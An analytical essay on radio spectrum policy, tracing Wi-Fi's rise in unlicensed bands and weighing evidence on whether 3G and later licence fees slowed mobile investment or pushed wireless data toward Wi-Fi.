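At its basic speed, the first 802.11 standard used 11 chips per bit, which gives 10.4 decibels, barely enough to pass the test. Its successor, 802.11b, sent 11 million bits per second with 11 million chips per second, and people inside and outside the FCC asked whether it still qualified. Nobody formally objected, and the FCC let the matter drop. Marcus had opposed the test because he believed customers would have abandoned the shoddy products anyway. According to Marcus Spectrum Solutions, the test nearly kept Wi-Fi off the market.

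As late as 1998, many people in the business doubted that wireless local networks would catch on. These networks were slower than cables and covered far less ground than mobile networks, which everyone expected to reach megabit speeds very soon, according to the Information Economy Project's summary of a history by two of the industry's pioneers. But Vodafone's first 3G cards, in 2004, still fell well short of a megabit per second, while 802.11b had offered 11 megabits over a short distance since 1999. That year, companies also founded the Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies that products from different makers work together. Apple offered Wi-Fi with its new iBook laptop, and other computer makers had to follow.

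Wi-Fi also had a rival in the 2.4 GHz band, a group of companies called HomeRF. HomeRF asked the FCC to allow wider hopping channels so that its devices could send data faster. The Wi-Fi companies fought the change for more than a year. The FCC approved it in August 2000, in its *Amendment of Part 15 of the Commission's Rules Regarding Spread Spectrum Devices* (2000), but by then Wi-Fi was well established, and HomeRF faded away. Evidently, companies already using an open-access band can still lobby to hold back newcomers.

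### How 802.11 devices share a channel

The 802.11 group wrote a requirement to take turns into its standard, although the 1985 rules did not require it. A device with data to send first listens to the channel. According to Myles in *The Trade-Off between Innovation and Regulation in Unlicensed Spectrum*, it treats the channel as busy if it detects the opening of another Wi-Fi transmission at −82 dBm or more, or radio energy of any kind at −62 dBm or more. The dBm scale measures power in decibels relative to one milliwatt, and a difference of 20 decibels is a factor of 100. A Wi-Fi device will therefore wait for another Wi-Fi signal that is 100 times weaker than the weakest signal of any other kind it would wait for.

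When the channel falls quiet, each waiting device picks a random number of short time slots so that they don't all transmit at once. It counts the slots down while the channel stays quiet, pauses if another device starts transmitting, and transmits when the count reaches zero. In 802.11b, devices first pick from 32 numbers, so two waiting devices have a 1 in 32 chance of picking the same one. If they collide, neither receives an acknowledgement, and each picks again from a range twice as large, which halves the chance that they collide again. This lets devices share the channel without a central controller, though as more join, each waits longer and gets a smaller share of the time.

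Myles thinks systems shared the 2.4 GHz band peacefully partly through luck. The market settled on one fairly cautious way of sharing, and the designers of Bluetooth and Zigbee, two other short-range systems, mostly kept to the gaps between Wi-Fi channels. Some mobile companies later backed LTE-U, a system that would use the unlicensed 5 GHz band and determine how much time to leave for Wi-Fi. Committees of Congress became involved in the resulting dispute. It did not arise in Europe, where LTE-U could not operate because the rules require devices to listen before transmitting. Myles works for Cisco, which sells Wi-Fi equipment, but the episode suggests that a voluntary convention may need the support of a rule once companies with other interests start using the band.

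### Open access or exclusive rights

Benkler attributes Wi-Fi's success to open access. Companies could build and sell a device without negotiating with the owner of a frequency, and they won customers by making equipment that handled interference well. Top Wi-Fi speeds rose from 2 megabits per second in 1998 to 1.3 gigabits in 2012, doubling about every eighteen months. Negus and Petrick (2009), drawing on their own experience in the industry, also call the FCC's rules its key enabler in *History of wireless local area networks (WLANs) in the unlicensed bands*.

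A comparison of American and European smart grids gives this view some support. American electricity companies mostly connect their smart grids by radio, and three-quarters of those systems use unlicensed bands. European companies use little radio, and nearly all of it is cellular. Benkler attributes the difference to Europe's shortage of unlicensed spectrum below 1 GHz, though the two electricity industries differ in other ways. Harvard Law School Library and the Ford Foundation paid for Benkler's market data.

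Thomas Hazlett, an economist at Clemson University, predicted in 2001 that successful open bands would become overcrowded. *5G Versus Wi-Fi* (Layton and Witkowski, 2021) notes that Wi-Fi does slow down in blocks of flats, where dozens of routers compete. But better equipment and the opening of the 5 GHz band have so far kept it useful.

Hazlett's case for exclusive licences doesn't depend on that prediction. *Rent-Seeking for Spectrum Sharing* argues that Wi-Fi links nearby devices and so complements the wide-area networks of mobile and broadband companies. A company with exclusive rights gains from relieving congestion on its own network. When iPhone users overloaded AT&T's network from 2007, the company built more base stations, bought more spectrum, upgraded its technology and charged heavy users more. In an open band, a company that paid to relieve congestion would have to share the benefit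 with its competitors. Hazlett adds that a lack of visible conflict doesn't prove that a band is being used well, because the right comparison is with its best alternative use.

The iPhone episode also supports Benkler's argument, because AT&T moved half of its iPhone traffic to Wi-Fi. *Governing complex externalities* (Hazlett, Palida and Weiss, 2023) offers broader evidence on flexible licences, which let the holder choose the technology and the service. It finds that wireless markets became far more crowded with users after regulators turned to these licences. But the finding rests on a before-and-after comparison, and demand for mobile data was rising fast anyway.

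Despite their tone, the two sides agree that regulators shouldn't dictate how companies use a band. Benkler observes that American operators could move to 3G on frequencies they already held because their licences were flexible, whereas European governments had to award new licences. Europe's rigid older licences were therefore one reason for the 3G auctions.

They disagree mostly about who should get the next band. Hazlett would hold an auction and let the Wi-Fi companies bid against everyone else. Ennis (2023), in *Advantages of Licence-Exempt Spectrum*, replies that Wi-Fi would lose even if it were worth more to society. Manufacturers would struggle to agree on how to split the cost, competition law would forbid many of them from bidding together, and the makers of future products would not be there to bid. A chip company could bid alone, but it could recover its money only by shutting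 out everyone else's chips. Policy Impact Partners commissioned the paper during a dispute over the 6 GHz band, but the argument about pooling bids is sound, so an auction price cannot show which use is worth more.

### Open bands that failed

If open access were enough, other open bands should have flourished too. Several did not.

In 1991 Apple was developing the Newton, a handheld computer, and asked the FCC for 40 MHz near 1.9 GHz where such devices could exchange data without a licence. Goldberg (2008), who was Apple's lawyer, explains what went wrong in *Grazing on the Commons*. The FCC created an unlicensed band there for personal communications services (PCS), but it provided only 20 MHz, half for data and half for voice. Microwave links already occupied the band, and manufacturers had to pay to move them. Apple could not sell a laptop that used the band until every link in the country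 had been moved, because a laptop can be used anywhere. Makers of office switchboards only had to avoid nearby links, since a switchboard stays in one place. Makers of switchboards and cordless phones controlled the body that collected the money and cleared the band. They had little interest in the data half, and Apple gave up. The FCC had not approved a single device for the data half by 2004, when it reassigned part of that half to licensed services. Cordless phones still use the voice half.

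Benkler concludes that collecting a fee from manufacturers before they can sell anything is close to impossible, and suggests that governments clear a band first and then charge per device. Jackson mentions another cause, that the 2.4 GHz band had almost the same physical properties as the PCS band, was four times as wide, and was available without the wait. An upfront charge did hold up a technology here, but it worked differently from the 3G fees, because a company that paid to clear the PCS band still had to wait until enough others had paid, while one that paid for a 3G licence could start building.

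Apple's next request, in 1995, was for 300 MHz around 5 GHz. The FCC opened the band in January 1997 without making anyone pay to clear it.

In 1999 the FCC set aside 75 MHz at 5.9 GHz, with no entry fee, for short-range links between vehicles and with roadside equipment, mainly to improve safety. In 2004 one commissioner expected such systems to spread soon, but by 2010 hardly anyone was using them. Public authorities would have had to pay for the roadside equipment, and many preferred to spend the money on extra road lanes. Electronic toll collection, the most widespread of the planned uses, mostly ran on the 900 MHz ISM band instead. A 2017 proposal to make the radios compulsory in new cars was never adopted. In November 2020 the FCC ordered that 45 MHz of the band go to Wi-Fi and the other 30 MHz stay with cars.

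| Open band | Opened | Permitted use | Main obstacle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 GHz | 1985 | Almost anything | Microwave ovens | Wi-Fi, Bluetooth |
| 5 GHz | 1997 | Almost anything at low power | Radar and satellites in some channels | More room for Wi-Fi |
| 1.9 GHz (unlicensed PCS), data half | 1993 | Data devices following a set protocol | Microwave links that makers had to pay to move | No market for data devices |
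| 5.9 GHz | 1999 | Vehicle and road systems | Cost of roadside equipment | 45 of 75 MHz to Wi-Fi in 2020 |

Benkler concludes that open bands do well when the rules are few and general, and badly when regulators design them for one purpose. The table supports this, although Benkler also describes an exception, a band the FCC reserved for medical monitors that hospitals rely on heavily.

Hazlett blames the trouble at 5.9 GHz on the band having no owner. He argues that an owner with a flexible licence could have sold or leased it to someone else once the car systems failed to appear. Instead, carmakers and internet companies lobbied the government for most of a decade. Hazlett estimates that exclusive licences for the 75 MHz would have been worth about $4.1 billion. His point about how slowly regulators correct their mistakes is fair. But an exclusive licence that allowed only car systems would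 have left the band stuck too, so the episode is stronger evidence against fixing a band's use in advance than against open access.

### Traffic, value and the 6 GHz band

The usual figures for how much data Wi-Fi carries measure different things. Benkler estimated that Wi-Fi carried between 40% and 70% of mobile broadband data in 2012. Myles wrote in 2017 that it carried more than half of the world's internet traffic. Myles's figure includes traffic to televisions and computers at home, which get their data through a fixed line, so it is a poor measure of competition between Wi-Fi and mobile networks.

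Most estimates of spectrum's economic value come from interested parties. CTIA, the American mobile industry's association, commissioned a study which found that 400 MHz of spectrum for 5G would add $274 billion to the US economy over six years. WifiForward, a coalition that campaigns for unlicensed spectrum, published a study in which the economist Raul Katz estimated that 1,200 MHz of unlicensed spectrum at 6 GHz would add $83 billion to GDP between 2020 and 2025, plus about $71 billion in benefits to producers and consumers. Layton and Witkowski conclude from comparisons of this kind that a megahertz of 5G spectrum is worth 4.5 times as much as one of Wi-Fi at 6 GHz. They admit that the method is imperfect. One weakness is that it measures the average value of a megahertz, but each additional megahertz adds less as a service gets more spectrum.

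Mobile operators and Wi-Fi now compete most directly over the 6 GHz band. The United States opened all 1,200 MHz of it to unlicensed devices in April 2020, while mobile operators elsewhere pressed for the upper part. Hong Kong held the first auction of 6 GHz licences for mobile networks in November 2024. The Communications Authority (2024) had decided to offer 400 MHz. Three operators each paid HK$210 million for 100 MHz, a total of HK$630 million (about $81 million), according to OFCA's *Conclusion of auction of radio spectrum in 6/7 GHz band* (2024). The remaining 100 MHz went unsold. Hutchison, the group that launched 3G in Britain and Italy, had qualified to bid but did not.

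*Hong Kong's 6 GHz spectrum auction*, by the global mobile operators' association GSMA, hails the sale as the start of a new era. *Key Lessons from Hong Kong's 6 GHz Spectrum Auction*, by Bubley, an independent telecoms analyst who favours unlicensed use of the band, calls it a warning. Bubley notes that the price was barely above the reserve and, per megahertz, a tenth of what Hong Kong had recently raised at 2.3 GHz. Hardly any mobile equipment for 6 GHz existed yet, signals at that frequency don't penetrate buildings well, and each licence required its holder to cover half the population within five years. By contrast, hundreds of millions of Wi-Fi devices already use the band in other countries.

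The low price of the 6 GHz licences was probably due partly to weak demand for mobile spectrum in Hong Kong generally. In a later sale, in October 2025, Hong Kong sold 50 MHz at 2.5/2.6 GHz, where mobile equipment is plentiful, for HK$202 million, according to OFCA's *Conclusion of auction of radio spectrum in 2.5/2.6 GHz band*. That is HK$4.04 million per megahertz, against a reserve price of HK$4 million reported in RCR Wireless' *Hong Kong opens applications for 2.5/2.6 GHz spectrum*. The 6 GHz licences fetched about half as much per megahertz, but both bands sold close to the minimum. Since the government offered the 6 GHz band only for public mobile services, the price does not show what it would have been worth to Wi-Fi users.

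## Whether licence fees slow investment

The 3G networks opened late both in countries that had charged hundreds of euros per person for licences and in countries that had charged nothing. This is roughly consistent with Binmore and Klemperer's argument that a one-time fee changes neither the prices an operator sets nor the network it builds. The mobile industry rejects this argument, and some economists think it fails when operators borrow heavily to pay the fee.

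### The sunk-cost argument

Suppose that an operator has paid L for a licence. It then sells a quantity q of calls and data, which brings in revenue R(q) and costs C(q) to supply, including the network. Its profit is

R(q) − C(q) − L

The operator can no longer change the licence fee, L, when it chooses its quantity, q. The same quantity and price therefore maximise its profit whether L is zero or £4 billion, and the same masts are worth building.

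Binmore and Klemperer, writing in 2001, asked readers to imagine that in 2010, with 3G services selling at the most profitable prices, the government refunded the licence fees with interest, as if the licences had been free. An operator that cut its prices in response would lose profit, so prices would stay the same and shareholders would keep the refund. Similarly, a developer who inherited a plot charges as much for a new house as one who paid the full price for the land, because the price depends on the housing market on the day of sale.

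The thought experiment is more convincing about prices than about network construction. The networks would already exist by 2010, so a refund then would come too late to help a company that had been short of money to build one.

Binmore and Klemperer accept that even a lump-sum fee could raise prices if it led to collusion. Firms might take the fee as a cue to settle on a higher price without discussing it. A firm left poorer by the fee might be more willing to risk an illegal agreement, especially if it could not pay the fine anyway. And an auction may favour the firms best at colluding, since they expect the highest profits. Binmore and Klemperer think that these effects are small and that good competition policy can prevent them.

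They worry more that operators will persuade politicians to let them charge high prices to recover their fees. Oftel, then the British telecoms regulator, was considering whether operators could charge more for connecting calls from other networks to recover these fees. Mackley's (2009) doctoral thesis at Swansea University, *3rd generation (3G) mobile telecommunication services*, reports that operators later cited their debts when they asked regulators for easier rules.

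Binmore and Klemperer's last exception to the sunk-cost argument is a company that cannot borrow enough to build its network, which they thought rare. By the summer of 2001, at least four of the five British winners had arranged the money to build theirs. Two winners said that the high price had encouraged them to develop 3G faster, although under the sunk-cost argument it should have made no difference. Binmore and Klemperer add that a cheap licence is a subsidy like any other, so its supporters need to explain why mobile operators deserve the money more than other industries do.

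### Gruber's model

Gruber looks at the period before the fee is sunk, and asks how many firms a market can support if each has to pay it. In the model, customers spend a fixed total s on mobile services, so a higher price means that they buy less. There are n identical firms, and each unit of service costs c to supply. Each firm chooses how much to sell, taking its rivals' sales as given, and the price settles at nc/(n − 1). At that price, a share 1/n of all revenue is left after running costs. Each firm's revenue is s/n, so it earns s/n² before paying for its network, I, and its licence, L:

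profit per firm = s/n² − I − L

Firms break even when this is zero, so the market supports

n = √(s/(I + L))

If s = 100 and I = 2.5, the market can support √40 firms when licences are free, which rounds down to six. If the government issues five licences, each firm earns 100/25 = 4 and has 1.5 left after paying for its network, so all five can pay at most 1.5 each without making a loss. If the fee is 3.75 each, the market supports only √(100/6.25) = 4 firms.

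Gruber calls this licence fee excessive because the market could have supported five firms without it. Gruber expects that a firm will then leave, the firms will collude, or the government will relax its conditions. In the example, all five firms could break even only by raising the price from 1.25 to about 1.45 times running costs. A bidder that expected such collusion might knowingly pay more than 1.5, and Gruber suggests that high bids could signal a willingness to collude. But firms able to collude would profit from doing so even if their licences were free. The fee makes collusion more likely only if it makes an agreement easier to reach or the firms more desperate for one.

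The fee alone doesn't imply that any firm will leave. Once a firm has paid the 3.75, it can build a network for 2.5 and earn 4, for a total loss of 2.25. If it walks away, it loses the whole 3.75. All five firms therefore do better by building, provided the fee is truly sunk. L belongs in the formula when calculating how many firms would enter if they could foresee their profits, but not when calculating how many will stay after paying.

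Something else must change before a firm leaves. If customers spend 60 rather than 100, five firms earn 2.4 each, which is less than a network costs. At least one should then give up, even if its licence was free. Unpaid instalments can have the same effect. Suppose a firm still owes 2 of its 3.75 fee and can escape the debt by returning the licence. Staying would then cost it another 4.5 and earn it only 4. Debts to lenders are more complicated, because returning the licence does not cancel them.

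Gruber treats the returned 3G licences as evidence that firms overbid. But Sonera had not won its Norwegian licence at auction, and returning it avoided only future costs. If a licence fee contributed to that decision, it was more likely the one in Germany, where Sonera's consortium with Telefónica had paid over $7 billion. MobilCom did owe billions for its licence, but it also had to build a network in a market with five competitors.

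Governments may have issued too many licences. Gruber notes that they usually offered one more than the number of existing operators, to attract newcomers, without working out whether the market could support another network. A simulation for the European Commission found that Germany, the Netherlands, the UK and Sweden, which had charged nothing for its licences, probably could not support all their 3G firms. The smallest Italian operator left the market in 2002, although second-generation licences in most of Europe had been free or fairly cheap. The returned licences therefore show that some firms no longer expected 3G to earn back what they still had to spend, which can happen with or without a high fee.

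### Royalties and annual fees

A royalty does affect an operator's later decisions, because the operator pays more as it sells more. Suppose each unit of service costs the same five firms 1 to supply. Without a royalty, the price is 1.25, and customers spend 100 in total and get 80 units. Each firm takes in 20, spends 16 on running costs and keeps 4. If the government takes 10% of revenue, the price rises by a ninth, to 1.39, and customers get only 72 units for the same 100. Each firm pays the government 2 but keeps 3.6, only 0.4 less than before, because supplying fewer units lowers its running costs. Customers bear most of the royalty by getting less for their money. A one-off fee of 2 would have come entirely out of each firm's profits and left the price at 1.25. According to Binmore and Klemperer, a fixed charge per call distorts the market even more than a percentage of revenue that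 raises the same amount of tax.

A royalty can also stop investment altogether. About twenty years before the British auction, the US Department of the Interior let oil companies bid for drilling rights by offering a share of their revenue, and speculators bid enormous shares. Most of the fields stayed undeveloped, because a company that has promised 80% of its revenue will develop a field only if the oil is worth more than five times what it costs to produce.

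A royalty shares risk between the government and the operator, because the operator pays little if it attracts few customers. Kwon, Lee and Oh (2010), in *Economic and policy implications of spectrum license fee payment methods*, find that royalties distort markets but can encourage firms to invest and governments to release more spectrum. Their model assumes a monopoly and no uncertainty, so it leaves out the benefit of sharing risk.

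An annual fee falls between a royalty and a lump sum. It does not rise with each call, so it gives an operator that keeps its licence no reason to change its prices or build fewer masts. But the operator can stop paying by giving up the licence, so the fee affects whether it keeps the spectrum. British operators pay annual fees after the first 15 to 20 years of a licence. Ofcom (2024) says it sets them at the estimated market value so that an operator with little use for its frequencies will sell or return them.

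The operators told Ofcom that the fees left them less able or willing to invest in standalone 5G, which doesn't rely on 4G equipment. Ofcom, which was defending its own policy, replied that it had seen no evidence of this. The operators had invested an average of £2.7 billion a year from 2017 to 2021, while the fees came to about £340 million a year. If the fees were abolished, the operators could spend the savings on dividends, debt repayments or networks abroad. Britain was also mid-range among comparable countries for investment per person and 5G coverage. That comparison is weak evidence, because geography and prices differ so much between countries. The Netherlands, for example, had the lowest investment per person but some of the best 5G coverage.

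In July 2025 Ofcom (2025) cut total licence fees from around £325 million to £265 million a year. Three (2025), the operator that Hutchison launched in 2003, had asked Ofcom to abolish the fees. It reported that Martin Cave, the economist who first proposed them, no longer supports them. Australia is having a similar debate over what to charge when licences expire, and Pentland (2026) reviewed the regulator's proposals in a paper for the country's mobile industry association.

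The sunk-cost argument does not cover fees that a government has yet to set. An operator may build less today if it expects the government to raise its charges once the network is profitable, because it will be in a weak position to bargain after it has built the network. Mackley makes this point about regulation in general. Spain gave operators some reason to fear such increases when it raised annual spectrum charges after awarding the 3G licences.

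### How debt can hold up a network

Suppose that one of the five firms borrowed the whole 3.75 for its licence and owns nothing else. A network would cost 2.5 and earn 4, so it is well worth building, but the firm would have to borrow the 2.5 too. If the first lenders have first claim on its income, they will take 3.75 of the 4, leaving 0.25 for the new lender. Nobody will then lend the firm 2.5 or buy new shares in it, a problem economists call debt overhang.

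The first lenders could rescue the project by letting the new lender collect its money first. They would then get 1.5, whereas they can expect nothing from a firm without a network. Such deals are hard to arrange when many bondholders share the debt, because each would prefer that the others give up their priority.

A firm with another good business doesn't need a deal. If the firm in the example had other assets worth 2.25, it could repay both loans in full, ignoring interest. The big operators had plenty of other income. According to Gruber, in 1997 Vodafone earned a 54% return on its capital, and TIM, the leading Italian operator, earned 137%. Debt overhang is therefore a plausible explanation for what happened to MobilCom, but a much less likely one for Vodafone.

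Debt can also make a firm delay a network it could still afford. Lenders charge heavily indebted companies higher interest, which reduces the present value of distant revenue. Mackley combines this effect with the value of waiting. A company that waits a year gives up some revenue, but it learns more about demand and can cancel the network if demand is poor.

Suppose that a network costs 2.5 and would be worth 4 if the firm built it now. In a year's time, it will be worth either 5.6 or 2.4, with equal probability, and the firm would build only in the good case. With future money discounted at 10%, waiting is worth

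½ × (5.6 − 2.5)/1.10 ≈ 1.41

Building now is worth 4 − 2.5 = 1.5, so the firm builds. If a higher cost of capital cuts all the values of the network by a tenth, building now is worth 3.6 − 2.5 = 1.1 and waiting is worth about 1.15, so the firm waits. The higher cost of capital lowers the value of both choices, but it lowers the value of waiting less because the firm might never build.

Mackley simulated a rise in the cost of capital from 7% to 7.5% and calculated how far the network's cost would have to fall for the operator to build immediately. The cost had to fall further when demand was harder to predict.

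How much this mattered in practice depends on how much the fees raised the cost of capital. Commentators expected BT to pay an extra £30 million a year in interest after its downgrades. That was about 0.1% of its debt, well below Mackley's half a percentage point, although BT's costs for new loans and new shares may have risen by more.

Mackley cites the economists Dixit and Pindyck, who argue that if capital markets work well, society gains nothing by hurrying a firm that is waiting to learn about demand. In 2001 operators did not know when 3G phones would arrive or what people would use them for, so they would have had reason to wait even if every licence had been free.

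A company's debts affect its spending in every country where it operates. Binmore and Klemperer point out that Telefónica's large payment in Germany was no reason for it to invest less there than in Spain, where its licence had cost almost nothing. If money was short, the company would cut the least promising projects first, wherever they were. The German and British fees could therefore have delayed networks in countries that charged little. That possibility weakens the evidence from the late networks in Finland and Sweden and makes the effect of debt hard to detect by comparing countries.

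### Studies of the 3G licences

Some rich countries auctioned their 3G licences while others held beauty contests. Park, Lee and Choi (2011), in *Does spectrum auctioning harm consumers?*, used this difference to estimate how auctions and fees affected consumer prices, launch dates and market structure in 21 OECD countries. They found no evidence of harm. They admit that their sample was small and their method simple, and with 21 countries only a fairly large effect would stand out. The shortage of handsets could also have hidden an effect on launch dates, since even an operator with a free licence and a finished network had to wait for phones.

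In *The effects of spectrum allocation mechanisms on market outcomes*, Kuroda and Baquero Forero (2017) followed seven market outcomes in 47 countries after auctions and beauty contests held between 2000 and 2008. They were testing newer theories that auctions harm consumers, either because the winners are in debt or because of the kind of firm that wins. They used two statistical methods to isolate the effect of auctions and found that 3G take-up was between 1.04% and 8.95% lower in the countries that held one.

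This study is the best evidence that the way governments sold 3G licences held the technology back, but it does not show that high fees were the reason. It compares auctions with beauty contests, regardless of what the winners paid. Switzerland and Britain both count as auctions, although Switzerland raised €20 a head and Britain €634, while Ireland charged €92 a head after a beauty contest. If debt from the fees was the cause, take-up should have suffered most where fees were highest, and comparing the two methods cannot test that. Take-up also depends on how many people want the service and can afford the phones, so it is an imperfect guide to investment.

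Cambini and Garelli (2017), in *Spectrum fees and market performance*, measured the fees themselves, for firms in 24 countries from 2005 to 2014. They found no significant correlation between the fees and the mobile industry's revenue. Revenue can stay the same when prices rise, if customers buy less, so this finding does not show that operators absorb the fees. In Gruber's model, customers always spend the same total, so even a royalty that raised prices sharply would leave revenue unchanged. The finding is also not direct evidence about investment.

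### Studies of 4G and 5G

The strongest claims that licence fees do harm come from research for the GSMA, whose members pay those fees. NERA Economic Consulting's *Effective Spectrum Pricing* (2018) firmly rejects the view that spending on spectrum has no effect on mobile services because it is a sunk cost. Castells and Bahia (2019), in *The impact of spectrum prices on consumers*, applied statistical models to rich and developing countries. GSMA Intelligence, the association's research arm, which employed them, describes the results as significant evidence that high spectrum prices cause worse service.

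*Global Spectrum Pricing* (Zagdanski, Castells and Bahia, 2025) is the largest study so far, covering more than 230 operators in 97 countries from 2014 to 2023. It measures the yearly cost of all an operator's spectrum as a share of its subscription revenue. In 2023 this share averaged 7.4%, ranging from 1% in Japan to 26% in India. The study found that operators with a share 10 percentage points higher had up to 6 points less coverage and 8% slower downloads. Elsewhere, the report puts these effects at about 4 points and 6%. A conference paper on the same research, *The Dynamics of Spectrum Cost in the Era of 4G and 5G* (Zagdanski, Castells and Bahia, 2025), gives a smaller reduction in coverage, of up to 2%.

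GSMA Intelligence's *Global Spectrum Pricing Methodology* (2025) explains how the team reached its estimates. The main equation has the form

outcome = γ × cost ratio + controls + country effect + year effect

The country effect removes anything about a country that stays constant, such as its mountains, and the year effect removes worldwide trends. The controls cover income, the share of people in rural areas, market concentration and the amount of spectrum each operator holds. Starting from the average cost ratio, an increase of one percentage point is associated with 0.44 points less 4G coverage and 0.59 points less 5G coverage.

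The cost ratio is an operator's spectrum cost divided by its revenue, so a poor network can raise the ratio by reducing revenue. An operator that pays 7 a year for spectrum and takes in 100 has a ratio of 7%. If it builds a poor network and its revenue falls to 70, the ratio rises to 10% although the fees are the same. High ratios could therefore be partly a result of poor networks, which would make high fees appear to affect networks more than they do. GSMA Intelligence recognises this possibility but thinks it unlikely that such a pattern would persist across many operators and years.

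As a check, the team measured cost per connection instead, and looked for factors that should affect the price of spectrum without directly affecting networks, such as the government's budget balance, its debt due within a year, and the share of licences sold at the reserve price. With this method, doubling the cost lowers 4G coverage by about 24 points, compared with about 4 using the simpler one. (The reported figures are 35 and about 5, but they treat a doubling as one full unit on a logarithmic scale, when it is really 0.69 of a unit.) GSMA Intelligence suggests that the method picks out operators on which prices have an unusually large effect.

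The estimate changes too much with the method to show how large the effect is, and other results from the check are odd. Spectrum tended to be cheaper when governments had more debt coming due, although the team had included this factor because it expected indebted governments to charge more. Higher spectrum costs also went with faster network response times, which GSMA Intelligence itself calls unexpected. For 5G coverage, the factors meant to explain price were too weakly related to it to give a reliable estimate.

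Even a sound estimate from these data would not refute Binmore and Klemperer, because their sunk-cost argument applies only to one-off payments, and the cost ratio combines these with annual fees. The team converts each one-off payment into an equivalent yearly sum. If the cost of capital is 8%, for example, £100 million paid at the start of a 20-year licence counts the same as an annual fee of £10.2 million.

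India had the heaviest burden of the countries that Zagdanski and colleagues single out, yet they report that its operators have recently sped up their 5G construction. They attribute this partly to cheaper new licences. For years, the Indian government had set reserve prices so high that some spectrum went unsold and unused. A fee can therefore hold back a network before anyone has paid it. The cost of older licences may have slowed the recent acceleration, but it did not prevent it.

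| Study | Sample | Measure of charges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | 21 OECD countries, 3G | Auctions and fees | No evidence of harm to prices, launch dates or market structure |
| Kuroda and Baquero Forero | 47 countries, awards of 2000–2008 | Auction or beauty contest | 3G take-up 1.04–8.95% lower after auctions |
| Cambini and Garelli | 24 countries, 2005–2014 | Fees | No significant link with industry revenue |
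| Zagdanski and colleagues | Over 230 operators in 97 countries, 2014–2023 | Yearly cost of all spectrum as a share of revenue | Up to 6 points less coverage and 8% slower downloads for a ratio 10 points higher |

These studies disagree partly because they measure different things. A fee could leave launch dates and revenue unchanged and still reduce coverage in the countryside, where a mast barely pays for itself. The studies also cover different periods. The 3G studies mostly concern large single payments, while by 2023 operators were bearing the cost of several generations of licences as well as annual fees. None of the four studies isolates the effect of a one-off fee on a company that borrows to pay it and then needs to borrow more, which is the case that matters most for 3G.

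The GSMA's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the British fees could have reduced coverage. At a cost of capital of 8%, £22.5 billion spread over 21 years comes to about £2.2 billion a year, or 17% of the British mobile industry's 2022 retail revenue of £12.9 billion. If the GSMA's main estimates held for fees that high, coverage would be roughly 8 to 10 percentage points lower than with free licences. The true figure could be quite different, because the calculation uses revenue from a much later year and 17% is above the 3% to 12% range of most operators in the data. But even this estimate, which comes from an industry that wants lower fees, implies that the network would still have been built, though with less coverage.

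## Whether the 3G fees sent wireless data to Wi-Fi

In July 2001, when European 3G was still at the prototype stage, the Brussels weekly European Voice (2001) predicted that cheaper technologies would get a once-in-a-lifetime chance to win 3G's customers. Operators had spent a fortune on licences and had to spend as much again on networks. Their debts had led them to cut subsidies on new handsets, and 3G might arrive more than two years late. The weekly blamed the delay itself on technical hitches.

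By 2002 Wi-Fi was the obvious candidate to carry wireless data instead of 3G. A company could set up a business-class hotspot, where the public can use a Wi-Fi network, for about $1,500. Most 3G base stations cost at least six figures, though they covered far more ground, according to InternetNews' *802.11 vs. 3G*. IEEE Spectrum's *Wi-Fi Hotspot Networks Sprout Like Mushrooms* cites an estimate by the consultancy Analysys that sending a megabit cost 0.2 to 0.4 eurocents over public Wi-Fi and 3 to 38 eurocents over GPRS, the upgrade to second-generation networks that operators were selling in the meantime. That July, Telefónica dropped its plans for 3G networks in four countries, after spending about €6.5 billion on spectrum. Around the same time it announced plans for public hotspots.

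According to the displacement argument, the fees left operators in debt, the debt made 3G late and expensive, and people who wanted wireless data used Wi-Fi instead. Nicholas Negroponte, the director of the MIT Media Lab, thought the industry had a more basic problem than debt. He told a congressional group that building towers might not be the future of telecommunications at all (UPI, 2002).

Forecasters disagreed about how much business Wi-Fi would take from 3G. Analysys expected operators to lose 10% of their 3G data revenue to public Wi-Fi in 2006. *Study touts WLAN as key to 3G mobile* (Waters, 2002) reported that the UMTS Forum, an industry association for 3G, estimated the direct effect at less than 1% of 3G revenue in 2005 and expected Wi-Fi to add $2.8 billion to the market. *European Hotspots No Threat to 3G* (Griffith, 2002) reported that an analyst at the Yankee Group, a research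 firm, also expected no significant loss.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not measure how much business the fees shifted to Wi-Fi. If Wi-Fi was going to take 10% of 3G's revenue because it was faster and cheaper, it would have done so even if every licence had been free. The fees shifted only the business that Wi-Fi gained because they delayed 3G, raised its price or made it worse.

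### Wi-Fi before the auctions

The FCC opened the unlicensed bands in 1985, and both the 11-megabit standard and Apple's Wi-Fi laptop date from 1999. Operators first paid the 3G fees in 2000, so the fees cannot have caused these developments, but they could have caused the growth that followed. *Wireless Internet Access* (Lehr and McKnight, 2003) cites a Yankee Group estimate that manufacturers had shipped more than 12 million Wi-Fi cards and base stations by July 2002, three-quarters of them in the previous year. Most of this equipment went into private networks in offices, universities and, increasingly, homes. A household that bought Wi-Fi to share one broadband line between two computers was not buying it as a substitute for 3G.

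The delay to 3G is more likely to have helped public hotspots, but the telecoms slump also hurt them. MobileStar, which ran hotspots in American cafés, went bankrupt in 2001. Metricom, which sold wireless internet access in unlicensed bands using its own technology, went bankrupt the same year. Lehr and McKnight blame the downturn and the lack of capital for new networks, the same shortage of money that supposedly sent data to Wi-Fi.

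### European rules on public hotspots

Several European governments at first did not let companies sell Wi-Fi access to the public. British regulations of 1999 exempted Wi-Fi equipment from licensing unless it was used to provide a telecommunications service to others as a business. BT lobbied for months to change this. In April 2002 it announced a network of hotspots while the regulator was still preparing its report on the 2.4 GHz band, according to the business technology magazine Information Age. In June the government lifted the restriction for that band through the Department of Trade and Industry's *The Wireless Telegraphy (Exemption) (Amendment) Regulations 2002*, which took effect on 8 July.

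France was slower because its telecoms regulator, ART, had to agree terms with the defence ministry, which wanted to protect military equipment. In June 2002 France still allowed only private wireless networks, and none outdoors on public property (ART, 2002). That November ART allowed public hotspots without individual authorisation. In 38 départements, including Paris, they could transmit at up to 100 milliwatts indoors. Elsewhere the old indoor limit of 10 milliwatts still applied to more than half of the band. By July 2003 ART had opened the band throughout the country (*L'ART libère le Wi-Fi dans toute la France*, 2003).

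The European Commission, in its *Commission Recommendation of 20 March 2003* (2003), noted that most member states already allowed public Wi-Fi and asked the rest to do the same, without requiring individual rights to the frequencies. In October, a draft of the UMTS Forum's *WLAN Spectrum Report* (2003) still listed Greece, Italy, Luxembourg and Spain as not allowing public Wi-Fi at 2.4 GHz. Their 3G fees ranged from nothing in Luxembourg to €212 per person in Italy, so the restrictions did not match the size of the fees.

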